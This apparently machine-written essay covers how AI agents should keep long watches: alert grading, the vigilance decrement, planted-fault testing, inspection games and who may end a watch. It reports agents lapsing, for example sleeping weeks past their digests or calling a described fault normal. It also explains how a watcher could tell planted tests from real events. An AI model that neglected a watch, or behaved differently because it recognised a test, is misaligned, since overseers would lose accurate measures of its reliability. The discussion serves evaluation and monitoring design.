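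An agent should also grade alerts by the cost of waiting. Suppose both tests fail at midnight, and waking the engineer costs $200 more than calling at eight in the morning. With a 91% chance of a fault, waiting eight hours costs about $606 on average, so the agent should call at once. If the fault were in the archive that loses only $20 a day, waiting would cost about $6, and the agent should leave it until morning.

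Grading alarms by urgency helps only if the top grades stay rare. The San Francisco monitors had four levels for a patient's condition, from a silent text message to three beeps that repeated until someone responded. The hospital had changed several alarms, including those for atrial fibrillation and for a fast or slow heart rate, from the manufacturer's silent setting to an audible one. Each change may have seemed prudent, but such changes add to the noise. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* recommends that only critical and urgent alarms reach staff.

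An alert should also contain enough information for the reader to judge its urgency. In the children's hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, the nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse outside the room couldn't tell a stopped heart from a loose sensor. The backup agent could write that two restores on separate machines had failed, that a real fault was about 91% likely, and that the last successful restore was at 2 a.m. the day before. If the fault persists, the agent should update that alert instead of sending a new one after every failed test.

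Minor findings can wait for a summary. If m of them arrive per day, each day's delay costs w dollars per finding, and each message takes k dollars' worth of the reader's attention, a summary every T days costs k/T + mwT/2 dollars per day. This has the same form as the cost of checking for faults, so the best interval is √(2k/(mw)) days. With two findings a day, $1 per finding for each day's delay, and $10 per message, the agent should send a summary about every three days.

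When nothing has happened, the agent should record its checks without sending a message. If it emailed the engineer every day to say the backups were fine, it would send about 1,000 of these emails for every fault. The engineer would probably stop opening them, and could then miss the email reporting a fault because it would look much like the others.

A simple separate program can help the engineer tell whether the agent has stopped checking or just has nothing to report. The program reads the record and alerts the engineer if the latest completed test is more than two days old. It should send that alert by a route that doesn't depend on the agent. The San Francisco monitors use a similar distinction. They show only a silent message when the heart signal is noisy, but sound a continuous foghorn tone if the noise lasts so long that they stop checking for dangerous rhythms.

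## Why attention fails in long quiet periods, and how to test for it

A log can prove that a watcher made its checks, but not that the watcher would have noticed a fault. People who watch for rare signals miss many of them, and usually miss more as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. AI agents don't get tired, but they could make similar errors for other reasons.

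### The clock test

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on how attention declines during long watches, starting with the first major laboratory studies, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps, and had to respond when it occasionally moved two steps at once. Mackworth found a clear drop in detections after the first half hour, with sounds as well as visual signals. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the drop. Urging them to pay special attention made no difference.

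In a later experiment, people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the watch went on, they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

These signals were brief. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detections don't decline over a watch if each signal stays in place until someone notices it. An agent looking for ten-minute dips in a share price is therefore in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, but an agent that tests backups isn't, because a broken backup is still broken at the next test.

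### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a watcher may detect fewer signals because it has become worse at telling them from everything else, or because it now requires more evidence before reporting one.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each observation gives the watcher evidence of a certain strength, which varies from one observation to the next but is higher on average when there is a signal. The watcher reports a signal when the strength passes a cutoff, called the criterion. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the watcher's sensitivity, or d′. If both sets of strengths follow normal distributions of equal width, then

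d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals the watcher wrongly reports, and z converts a share into standard deviations (z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84).

The table shows two ways detections might fall from 80% to 60%. The last column gives the criterion in standard deviations above the average for non-signals.

| | Signals reported | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
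|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.28 |

An agent whose criterion is too strict needs to be told to report at a lower probability, while one with low sensitivity needs better evidence or a better model.

Early researchers disagreed about which change occurs in people. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. Parasuraman later found that the criterion became stricter in all the conditions he tested, but sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 conditions in 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them.

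Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this apparent loss comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose a watcher's sensitivity stays at 4, but a stricter criterion lowers detections from 80% to 60% and false alarms from about 8 to about 1 in 10,000. A researcher who records 500 non-signals in each half of the watch will probably see no false alarms in either half. Detections then fall while recorded false alarms stay at zero, which looks like lost sensitivity.

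To test this, they had people look for the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they analysed only the animal names, people's criterion still became stricter, but their sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can imitate a loss of sensitivity, but think the claim that sensitivity never falls goes too far.

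People may also stop paying attention for a while. Someone who is daydreaming misses signals and raises no false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses but no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity.

### Why people miss more as time passes

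According to resource theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. In underload theories, people's minds wander because a quiet watch gives them too little to do. A third explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are and sensibly become more reluctant to report one.

The case for sensible adjustment is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a watcher with a sensitivity of 2.12 considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If half of all observations contain a signal, the best criterion catches 86% of them. If only 1 in 100 does, the evidence must be 99 times as likely with a signal as without one before a report is justified. When the evidence has to be R times as likely, the best criterion is

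d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

With R at 99, this gives 3.23, and the watcher reports only 14% of signals. That is the best policy if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. But if a miss is 99 times as bad, R falls to 1 and the watcher should again report 86%. So a watcher that becomes stricter because signals are rare is making a mistake if it ignores how bad a miss is.

Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports a version of this explanation, in which people often start by expecting too many signals and then report fewer to match the actual number. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, also reports the view that changes in motivation and effort make people stricter about what they report as a signal, and that this explains much of the decline.

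Adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because other changes also help. In the 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 on a standardised scale without feedback and by 0.40 with it. A simple resource theory doesn't easily explain why feedback, or Mackworth's telephone call, would restore a used-up capacity. But feedback may work by making people try harder, and a call also gives them a short rest, so neither result rules the theory out.

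Alertness also affects sustained attention, in other animals as well as people. Jumping spiders respond less as a task goes on, and caffeine reduces the decline. Dolphins kept detecting a target sound for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to explain all the findings, since several causes may operate at once.

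### Rare targets in visual search

Rare targets are also easy to miss when they stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the brief signals in vigilance experiments with the images that radiologists and airport screeners examine, which stay visible until the person moves on.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. This is now called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared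 less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

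The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was no target, which may have taught people to expect none. So feedback doesn't always help, and a principal who replies "good, nothing there" to every empty report may train the watcher to miss things.

Attention may still play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. That doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of a stricter criterion, since mind wandering also reduces both correct reports and false alarms.

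The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, even when there was no target, but it returned when they then had to say whether that item was a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

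In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered extra images with known targets through the search and told people afterwards where each target was. Their first experiment added 50 of these to 250 ordinary images, 10% of which had a target. People found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with no significant rise in false alarms.

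In a second experiment, people searched for both the letter T and the letter O. When every extra image contained one of these letters, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. People apparently learned from the extra images what to look for, so the images would do little to help them notice an unfamiliar kind of fault.

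### When a miss is not complacency

People who supervise reliable machines may also check them too rarely. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarises studies in which human operators checked an automated system less as its failures became rarer, a pattern researchers often call complacency.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who can't look everywhere at once will miss some events even with the best possible plan. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal watcher would have.

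For example, suppose an operator can look at only one of two screens each minute. Each warning lasts one minute, and all warnings matter equally. Over 1,000 minutes, 50 warnings appear on the left screen and ten on the right. The best plan is to watch the left screen the whole time, which catches 50 warnings and misses ten. A researcher who recorded only the right screen would see the operator miss every warning, even though the operator was following the best plan.

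Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered in a 2010 review that researchers can meet this standard by recording which information people check and comparing it with what the task requires. Some experiments had done this and found that people checked too little.

Moray and Inagaki's point helps a principal avoid blaming a watcher unfairly, but the principal also needs to know whether the watch is good enough. An agent may check at the best rate for its own estimate of the hazard and still check too rarely because that estimate is too low. It may also give false alarms more weight than the principal would. The remedy is to correct the estimate or the weight, since telling the agent to be more careful changes neither.

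### What could cause similar errors in language models

A language model's weights normally stay the same during a watch, so given exactly the same input, it is as likely to notice a fault on day 500 as on day 1. But its input changes as the record of earlier checks grows. The record may crowd out the instructions, and hundreds of "nothing found" entries may make the model more likely to write the same again. The record may also lead the model to treat faults as less likely. This is partly justified, but models that learn odds from a list of outcomes can give rare events too little weight.

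*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of decline in nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its index tracks how much attention a model gives to the original prompt as it writes, how far the model's internal state has moved from where it started, and whether its word choices have become too predictable or too erratic. The index was good at predicting when the text would deteriorate. Attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout with an input of 1,446 tokens, but stayed much higher with 192 tokens.

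This decline occurs within a single long piece of text, whereas an agent on watch usually writes a short reply at each check. Today's leading models are also far larger and handle much longer inputs. The study therefore suggests one way instructions could lose their influence, but it doesn't show that this happens during a watch.

Mao tested reactions to rare faults more directly by having three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters repeatedly use a tool that failed at rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations seemed longest at a failure rate of 1 in 20, but the variation across rates wasn't statistically significant.

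Some models described a fault accurately and then called the result normal. Qwen3 8B did this in two of three cases when nobody told it that the tool had failed, and hedged in the third. When the researcher told the models about the failure, all three models called it unusual every time. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a strict criterion than a failure to detect the fault, although three cases per model are very few. A rule that compares each result with an expected value would avoid relying on the model's idea of what is normal.

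Mao's sessions had at most 50 trials. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 95% of them would contain no failure, so Mao had to insert a failure after a history of successes. That history was partly artificial, so the models had not worked through a long quiet period themselves.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a long watch. It replayed weeks of real news, market data and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. Agents had eight tasks, such as sending a daily digest or warning of news before it moved a market price. Some agents chose how long to sleep, some wrote a program to watch in their place, and others scheduled their own future sessions.

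In one run, an agent using Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent its daily digest for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. Another agent decided to wait for more comments before sending notifications, and missed them.

Other failures were present from the start and did not worsen with time, so a rest would not have helped. When agents had to pick out Reddit posts that would become popular, they often chose a sleep interval at the start and kept it. One run with a 12-hour interval scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs with six-hour intervals scored 38. In another run, the agent did nothing each time it woke.

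The study doesn't measure a vigilance decrement. The lapse after a week is a single case, each set-up had three to six runs, and the researchers left out the most expensive models. Most tasks also gave the agents something to do every few hours or days. On every task, scores varied more between repeated runs of the same set-up than between models or waking methods, so one successful trial run is weak evidence that an agent will keep a good watch next time.

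The early endings Maldaner and colleagues saw came within 40 minutes, so we can infer little from them about weeks of silence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, finds no general, tested theory of why performance gets worse and calls some of the evidence contradictory.

None of these studies shows whether an agent becomes less likely to notice a rare event after many empty checks. An experiment could test this by planting the same fault after 10, 100 and 1,000 empty checks and counting both detections and false alarms. Giving some agents the full record of earlier checks and others only a short summary would show whether the record causes any decline.

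### How many planted events are enough

Planting events is also the best way to test a watcher already on duty. Suppose the backup company thinks its agent is equally likely to work perfectly or to miss every fault. After 90 days without an alarm, the probability that the agent misses every fault has risen only from 50% to 52%, because even a perfect agent would probably have had nothing to report.

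Airports already test screeners with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe as adding a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low get more training. The backup company could test its agent similarly by giving it a copy of a backup with an expired key, while leaving the real backups alone.

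To show with 95% confidence that the agent catches at least 95% of planted faults, the company needs to plant at least 59, and 59 is enough only if the agent catches every one. If the true detection probability were 95%, the chance of catching n independent faults in a row would be 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59. The rule of three gives about the same result, since it puts the upper bound on the miss rate after 59 faults without a miss at 3/59, or about 5%.

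| Detection probability to show | Plants needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

A good agent can easily fail this test, since one that catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. The company could decide in advance to use 93 plants and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence and lets this agent pass 76% of the time. It can't keep adding plants after a miss until the result looks good, because that gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

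Collecting 59 cases would take about 160 years with real faults, but just over a year with one planted fault a week. However, an agent that remembers the planted faults has seen a fault every week, so it may be more alert than one that has seen none for months. The agent should also leave planted faults out of its estimate of the daily hazard rate, which they would otherwise raise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7.

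With AI agents, unlike with people, the company can avoid this problem by running 59 copies and giving each a long record of successful restores, then a single fault. The records should come from the agent's own past sessions where possible. Mao warns that a model may react differently to a history someone else wrote, even if the events are the same.

The company also has to count false alarms on sound backups, because an agent that reports a fault after every check would catch all 59. And the 95% applies only to the kinds of fault the company planted. A test with 59 expired keys wouldn't show whether the agent would notice that half the customer records were missing.

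### Plants that the watcher can recognise

A planted test is misleading if the watcher can tell it from a real event. Suppose every test backup has "test" in its file name or arrives at nine on Monday morning. An agent could catch all 59 and still miss half of all real faults. This could happen without the agent trying to deceive anyone, because the file name or arrival time is a clue that real faults don't have.

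The company can look for such clues by mixing planted faults with records of past faults and asking a person or another model to sort the planted from the real. If the sorter does clearly better than chance, the planted faults need to be more realistic. If there are few past faults to compare, the company can at least vary the time, size and kind of the planted faults, and send them through the same route as ordinary backups.

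Planted faults can also mislead the people who receive the alarms. If a fault is planted every week and a real one occurs every 1,000 days, about 143 faults are planted for every real one. An engineer who got all those alarms would soon assume that each new one was a test, which adds to alarm fatigue. A separate program can hold the list of planted faults and intercept most test alarms after the agent sends them. A few should still reach the engineer, to show that the whole route works.

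Planted test items are useful for measuring how well an agent keeps watch, but they may not improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test images was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

### Fresh contexts and rotation

Breaks help people, and the closest equivalent for an agent is a new session with a short prompt, which removes the long record and puts the instructions back near the start of the input. But a new session doesn't rest the model, and it can recreate the conditions that caused an earlier mistake.

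*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found this problem in small models that repeated a failed tool call. Deleting the failed step restored the exact input that had produced it, so a model that always picks its most likely answer made the same call again. Keeping the failed call word for word also tended to make the model repeat it. The study recommends changing the input without including the failed call in it. The study examined failed calls, not missed events, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that overlooks an intruder in a log. A new session with the same model, prompt and log may well overlook the intruder again.

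In Jin and colleagues' tests on two tasks that involved using a website, agents that scheduled their sessions did better than agents that chose how long to sleep, which sometimes skipped whole days. The scheduling agents did worse at forecasting, where they woke most often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty.

Jin and colleagues also ran three agents side by side and each day accepted the work of whichever had done best so far. This raised scores on the Reddit task in every set-up they tried, at an average of 1.61 times the cost, but didn't consistently help with market news. The method needs early feedback on which agent is doing well. A quiet watch provides none, so planted events would have to supply it.

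Rotating between different models, or between a model and a fixed script, helps most if they miss different things. The company can check this by giving both the same planted test events. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools, because the old agent's 59 detections don't show how reliable the new one is.

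## Watching people or programs that react to being watched

People who might break a rule often hold back when they think someone is checking, and programs can behave similarly. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that cut their emissions during official tests. In such cases, watching prevents some of the events the agent is looking for. The decision to stop depends on how often those events would happen if the agent weren't watching, but its record only shows how often they happen while it is.

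### A tenfold error

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a year, and an agent checks each one for overbilling at a cost of $10. The suppliers know about the checks. The agent catches every overbilled invoice. It finds one a year, which would have cost the company $3,000 if missed. Going by this record, the checks cost $10,000 a year and save $3,000, so the company should stop them.

Without the checks, however, suppliers would overbill ten times a year, costing the company $30,000. The checks prevent all of that loss, $3,000 by catching one invoice and $27,000 by deterring the other nine. Stopping them would leave the company $20,000 a year worse off, although it would appear from the record to save $7,000.

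In general, if events happen at a rate λ₀ without the watch and λ₁ with it, each undetected event costs L, and the detection probability is d, the watch saves

(λ₀ − λ₁)L + λ₁dL.

The first term is deterrence and the second is detection. The agent's log contains evidence only about the second.

If the checks deter everyone, five years without overbilling are just as likely when the unwatched rate is ten a year as when it is zero, so waiting longer doesn't help the agent tell the two apart. An agent that treated those years like the quiet days in the backup example would lower its estimate of the hazard rate and check less often, which would weaken the deterrent that had prevented the overbilling.

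Deterrence can also become an excuse for never stopping the checks. If suppliers would overbill only once a year without them, the company is wasting $7,000 a year, but its log would look the same as if the checks were deterring overbilling.

The record also depends on how visible the checks are. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections, explains that uniformed inspectors deter more people from travelling without a ticket, while inspectors in plain clothes may catch more of those who do. So if detections rise after inspectors switch to plain clothes, that doesn't prove that more people have stopped paying.

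### The simplest inspection game

Game theorists have studied this kind of conflict since the 1960s, at first for arms control. In *Inspection games* (2002), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey the field, which now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring. In the simplest game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and another party decides whether to break a rule, and neither knows the other's choice in advance.

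Suppose a violator gains g when unseen, loses f when caught, and gets nothing by complying. If the inspector inspects with probability p, a violation is worth on average

(1 − p)g − pf.

This is zero when p = g/(g + f). Violators gain on average only when inspections are rarer than that.

Suppose an inspection costs c and prevents a loss of l if there is a violation. If violations occur with probability q, the inspector gains an average of ql − c per inspection, which is zero when q = c/l.

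If the inspector always inspected, nobody would violate and the inspections would be a waste, but if the inspector then stopped, everyone would violate and inspections would be worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is therefore for both to choose at random with these two probabilities.

Suppose a supplier that overbills gains $3,000 if it isn't caught and loses a contract worth $27,000 if it is. The company then checks 3,000/(3,000 + 27,000), or 10%, of invoices. Since a check costs $10 and saves $3,000 when it catches overbilling, suppliers overbill on 1 invoice in 300, or about three a year.

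If the penalty rises to $57,000, overbilling is no longer profitable when the company checks 10% of invoices, so suppliers stop. The checks then cost more than they save, so the company cuts back until it checks only 5%, at which point suppliers are indifferent again. They still overbill on 1 invoice in 300, because that rate depends only on c and l. The company spends less on checks but misses more of the overbilling, so its total loss stays at $10 per invoice.

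In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), Tsebelis concluded that harsher penalties don't reduce offending. In *Does Punishment Matter?* (2007), Pradiptyo revised the payoffs in Tsebelis's model using empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the original result assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise to keep each other indifferent between their options.

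The result also changes if the inspector keeps the fine. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), Avenhaus analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The equilibrium inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare evasion is the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine reduces evasion because it makes each inspection more profitable. In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors.

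### Committing to a random schedule

The company can do much better if it commits to a checking rate and suppliers believe it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If the company announces that it will check a random 11% of invoices whatever happens, overbilling no longer pays. The checks cost $1,100 a year, compared with a total loss of $10,000 in the equilibrium without commitment. A higher penalty is now useful because it lets the company deter suppliers with fewer checks. But an 11% sample would miss most honest billing mistakes, and it wouldn't stop a supplier who ignored the risk.

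If a check reveals a violation only with probability d, the company has to check at a rate of at least g/(d(g + f)) to deter suppliers. With these numbers, checks that catch less than 10% of overbilling can't deter it even if the agent checks every invoice.

A commitment to keep checking is hard to maintain, because after a year without problems each check looks like a waste. A program that draws the sample automatically could help, as long as nobody switches it off because it finds nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a related game to an AI system and its auditor.

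The watched party also learns from periods without checks. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm think this is less likely. Suppose a working inspector audits in 30% of months and an under-resourced one in 5%, and the firm starts with a 10% belief that its inspector is under-resourced. After 12 months without an audit, that belief rises to 81%, and the audit rate the firm expects falls from 27.5% to about 10%. Lukyanov shows that the firm may then violate the rules even if a working inspector is trying as hard as possible. An audit lowers the firm's belief that its inspector is under-resourced, even if it finds nothing, because it shows that audits still happen.

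### Predictable checks and known end dates

A supplier who knows when the checks will end can wait and overbill afterward. At a 10% checking rate, overbilling now is worth nothing on average, while overbilling after the checks end is worth $3,000, minus whatever the delay costs. The checks may then only postpone the violations, and the record will look clean until they end.

A limited number of visible inspections creates a similar problem. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods and a violator who can count the visits and act freely once they run out. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in four weeks, and a violator loses as much when caught as they gain when unseen. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/5 in the first week. If the inspection is still unused, the probability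 rises to 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The violator can still expect 60% of the full gain, compared with 50% if the visits were invisible. If the inspector can commit to the random schedule, von Stengel finds that the other party complies for as long as any inspections remain.

An agent can avoid running out of checks by making a separate random draw each hour or day, with the same chance of a check every time. Past checks then don't help anyone predict the next one. But with completely random checks, a lasting fault goes unnoticed for twice as long on average as with regular checks at the same rate, because it is more likely to begin during a long gap between checks than a short one.

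For the backups, checking at random times would raise the lowest achievable cost from $1.41 to $2.00 a day with no benefit, since the timing of the checks doesn't affect whether a key expires. Checking once at a random moment in each fixed period would cost about $1.53 a day, but anyone who saw the check would know there wouldn't be another until the next period.

Random checks are also harder to organise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviews of AI developers, says periodic reviews are easier to plan and staff, and standardised ones let evaluators compare results over time. It also notes that unannounced visits are standard practice in nuclear safeguards and food and drug regulation. Reviewers can combine periodic reviews with unannounced visits.

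Even when people react to the timing of checks, predictable checks are sometimes better than random ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023), Ball and Knoepfle consider an employer who inspects to make sure a worker is making an effort. Predictable inspections are best when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns, which is closer to the situation in most watches.

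### Evidence from roads, markets and air monitors

Ontario abolished automated speed cameras in November 2025. *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras*, a Canadian Press report from June 2026, describes a city study which found that the share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2% to 8.1%, and that speeds rose at 101 of the 104 locations with comparable data. Wilson (2026), covering the same study for the broadcaster CP24, reports that the locations were school and community safety zones and that the number of drivers at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by nearly 400%. Speeding was therefore a quarter to a fifth as common with the cameras as without them. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the season, but a rise at nearly every location is unlikely to be chance.

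A trial at 183 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan compared predictable with less predictable checkpoints for drunk drivers, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. The researchers randomly assigned stations either to keep their checkpoints at the best location or to rotate them among three. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues report that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. These figures cover the two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry (Banerjee, 2017). Rotation put some checks on roads where there had been less offending, and the researchers estimated that the best policy would put half of all checks there.

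Frequent checks can backfire if people learn the schedule from them. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a randomised trial with Chilean vendors who were selling fish illegally. Inspectors visited on either predictable or unpredictable schedules, and mystery shoppers measured sales independently. Inspections were less effective when they were predictable or frequent, because vendors learned to get around them. An earlier version, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often when inspections were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement.

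The effect of a known schedule can also be small. Many air quality monitors in the United States used to run only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used 13 years of satellite data from around 1,193 such sites and found that pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county risked a penalty because the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard. Around monitors that ran every day, pollution did not differ between the same two sets of dates.

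Zou also looked at 490 sites where monitoring had ended. The gap at these sites was about 2.1% before monitoring ended and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others, which suggests that pollution on unmonitored days had already been roughly at its unwatched level. Daily monitoring would prevent anyone from timing pollution around the schedule, but it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

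### How to learn the unwatched rate

Records from before the watch are the safest source because using them doesn't require pausing the checks. The invoice agent could review invoices from the year before it started, when suppliers didn't expect checks. Old records are less useful if nobody can tell which cases were violations. They may also be misleading if conditions have changed, or if the company started the watch after an unusually bad year. After such a year, overbilling would probably have fallen somewhat even without checks.

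Comparison sites help separate the effect of the watch from other changes. Zou matched each retired monitor with an average of 31 monitors in the same state that stayed in use. Pollution had been rising around both groups before the monitoring ended, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have been misleading. The method fails if the watch also affects the comparison sites. It exaggerates how many violations the checks prevent if they push some to a comparison site, and understates the number if people there also become more careful.

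The most direct method is to reduce the watch in stages, at randomly chosen places and times, while continuing it elsewhere. The invoice company could pause checks for half of its suppliers for three months and review those invoices afterwards. At the unwatched rate of ten overbilled invoices a year, it should expect 1.25 during the pause, at a cost of up to $3,750. But it would still have a 29% chance of seeing none, so finding none in one pause would prove little.

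Timing can also distort the result. Suppliers may take months to notice that the checks have stopped, so a short pause can make the unwatched rate look too low. Or they may have been waiting for the checks to end and commit a burst of postponed violations in the first weeks, which would make the rate look too high. Where a single violation could be catastrophic, even a brief pause may be too dangerous.

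All three methods need a way to measure violations without deterring them, such as Zou's satellite or the mystery shoppers in Chile. The watched party also shouldn't control that measure. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local air monitors shut down more often when officials expected high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Averaging only the recorded readings would make the air in such places look cleaner than it was.

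## Who may end a watch, and how to hand it over

An agent that judged the invoice checks by its own log would have recommended stopping them, and the company would have lost $20,000 a year. Even when a watch is no longer worth continuing, the agent may not be entitled to end it. A night guard may be right that nobody will break into the warehouse before morning, but the owner has paid for cover until six and should decide whether the guard can go home early.

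### Reasons to leave the decision to the principal

The principal usually knows more about the stakes than the agent does. The backup agent assumes that each day of undetected failure costs the company $2,000, a figure it can't learn from the backups. If the company signs a contract that raises the loss to $20,000, the agent may never find out. Other people may also rely on the watch in ways that wouldn't appear in the agent's log. The company's insurer may require regular test restores, or the engineers may have dropped their own tests because the agent runs one every day.

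*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude often has limited context and may not know what other people are already doing about a problem. The passage is about an agent tempted to intervene in a suspected fraud, but an agent tempted to stop a watch has the same limitation. The document also compares Claude to a surgeon, who should turn down an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through, because unfinished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. So the best time for an agent to question whether a watch is worthwhile is before accepting it.

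OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an assistant to keep to the limits it has agreed with the user, even when breaking them seems to be in the user's interest. Only the user or developer can change those limits. The rule is mainly aimed at assistants that do too much, so it gives less guidance on those that stop early.

### Reasons to give the agent some discretion

People forget tasks they have set up, and a forgotten watch keeps costing money. At the prices Park and colleagues list, rereading a 100,000-token session every hour costs about 55 cents per check, or $13.20 a day.

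Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the user still needs this watch, and that the watch prevents $60 of losses a day if they do. Continuing prevents an expected loss of $6 a day, which is less than the watch costs. But stopping without asking gives up a 10% chance of a net saving of $46.80 a day, or $4.68 a day on average. If answering a question takes $5 worth of the user's time, asking pays for itself in just over a day. While the agent waits for an answer, it can move the watch to a fresh session, where a check costs about three cents.

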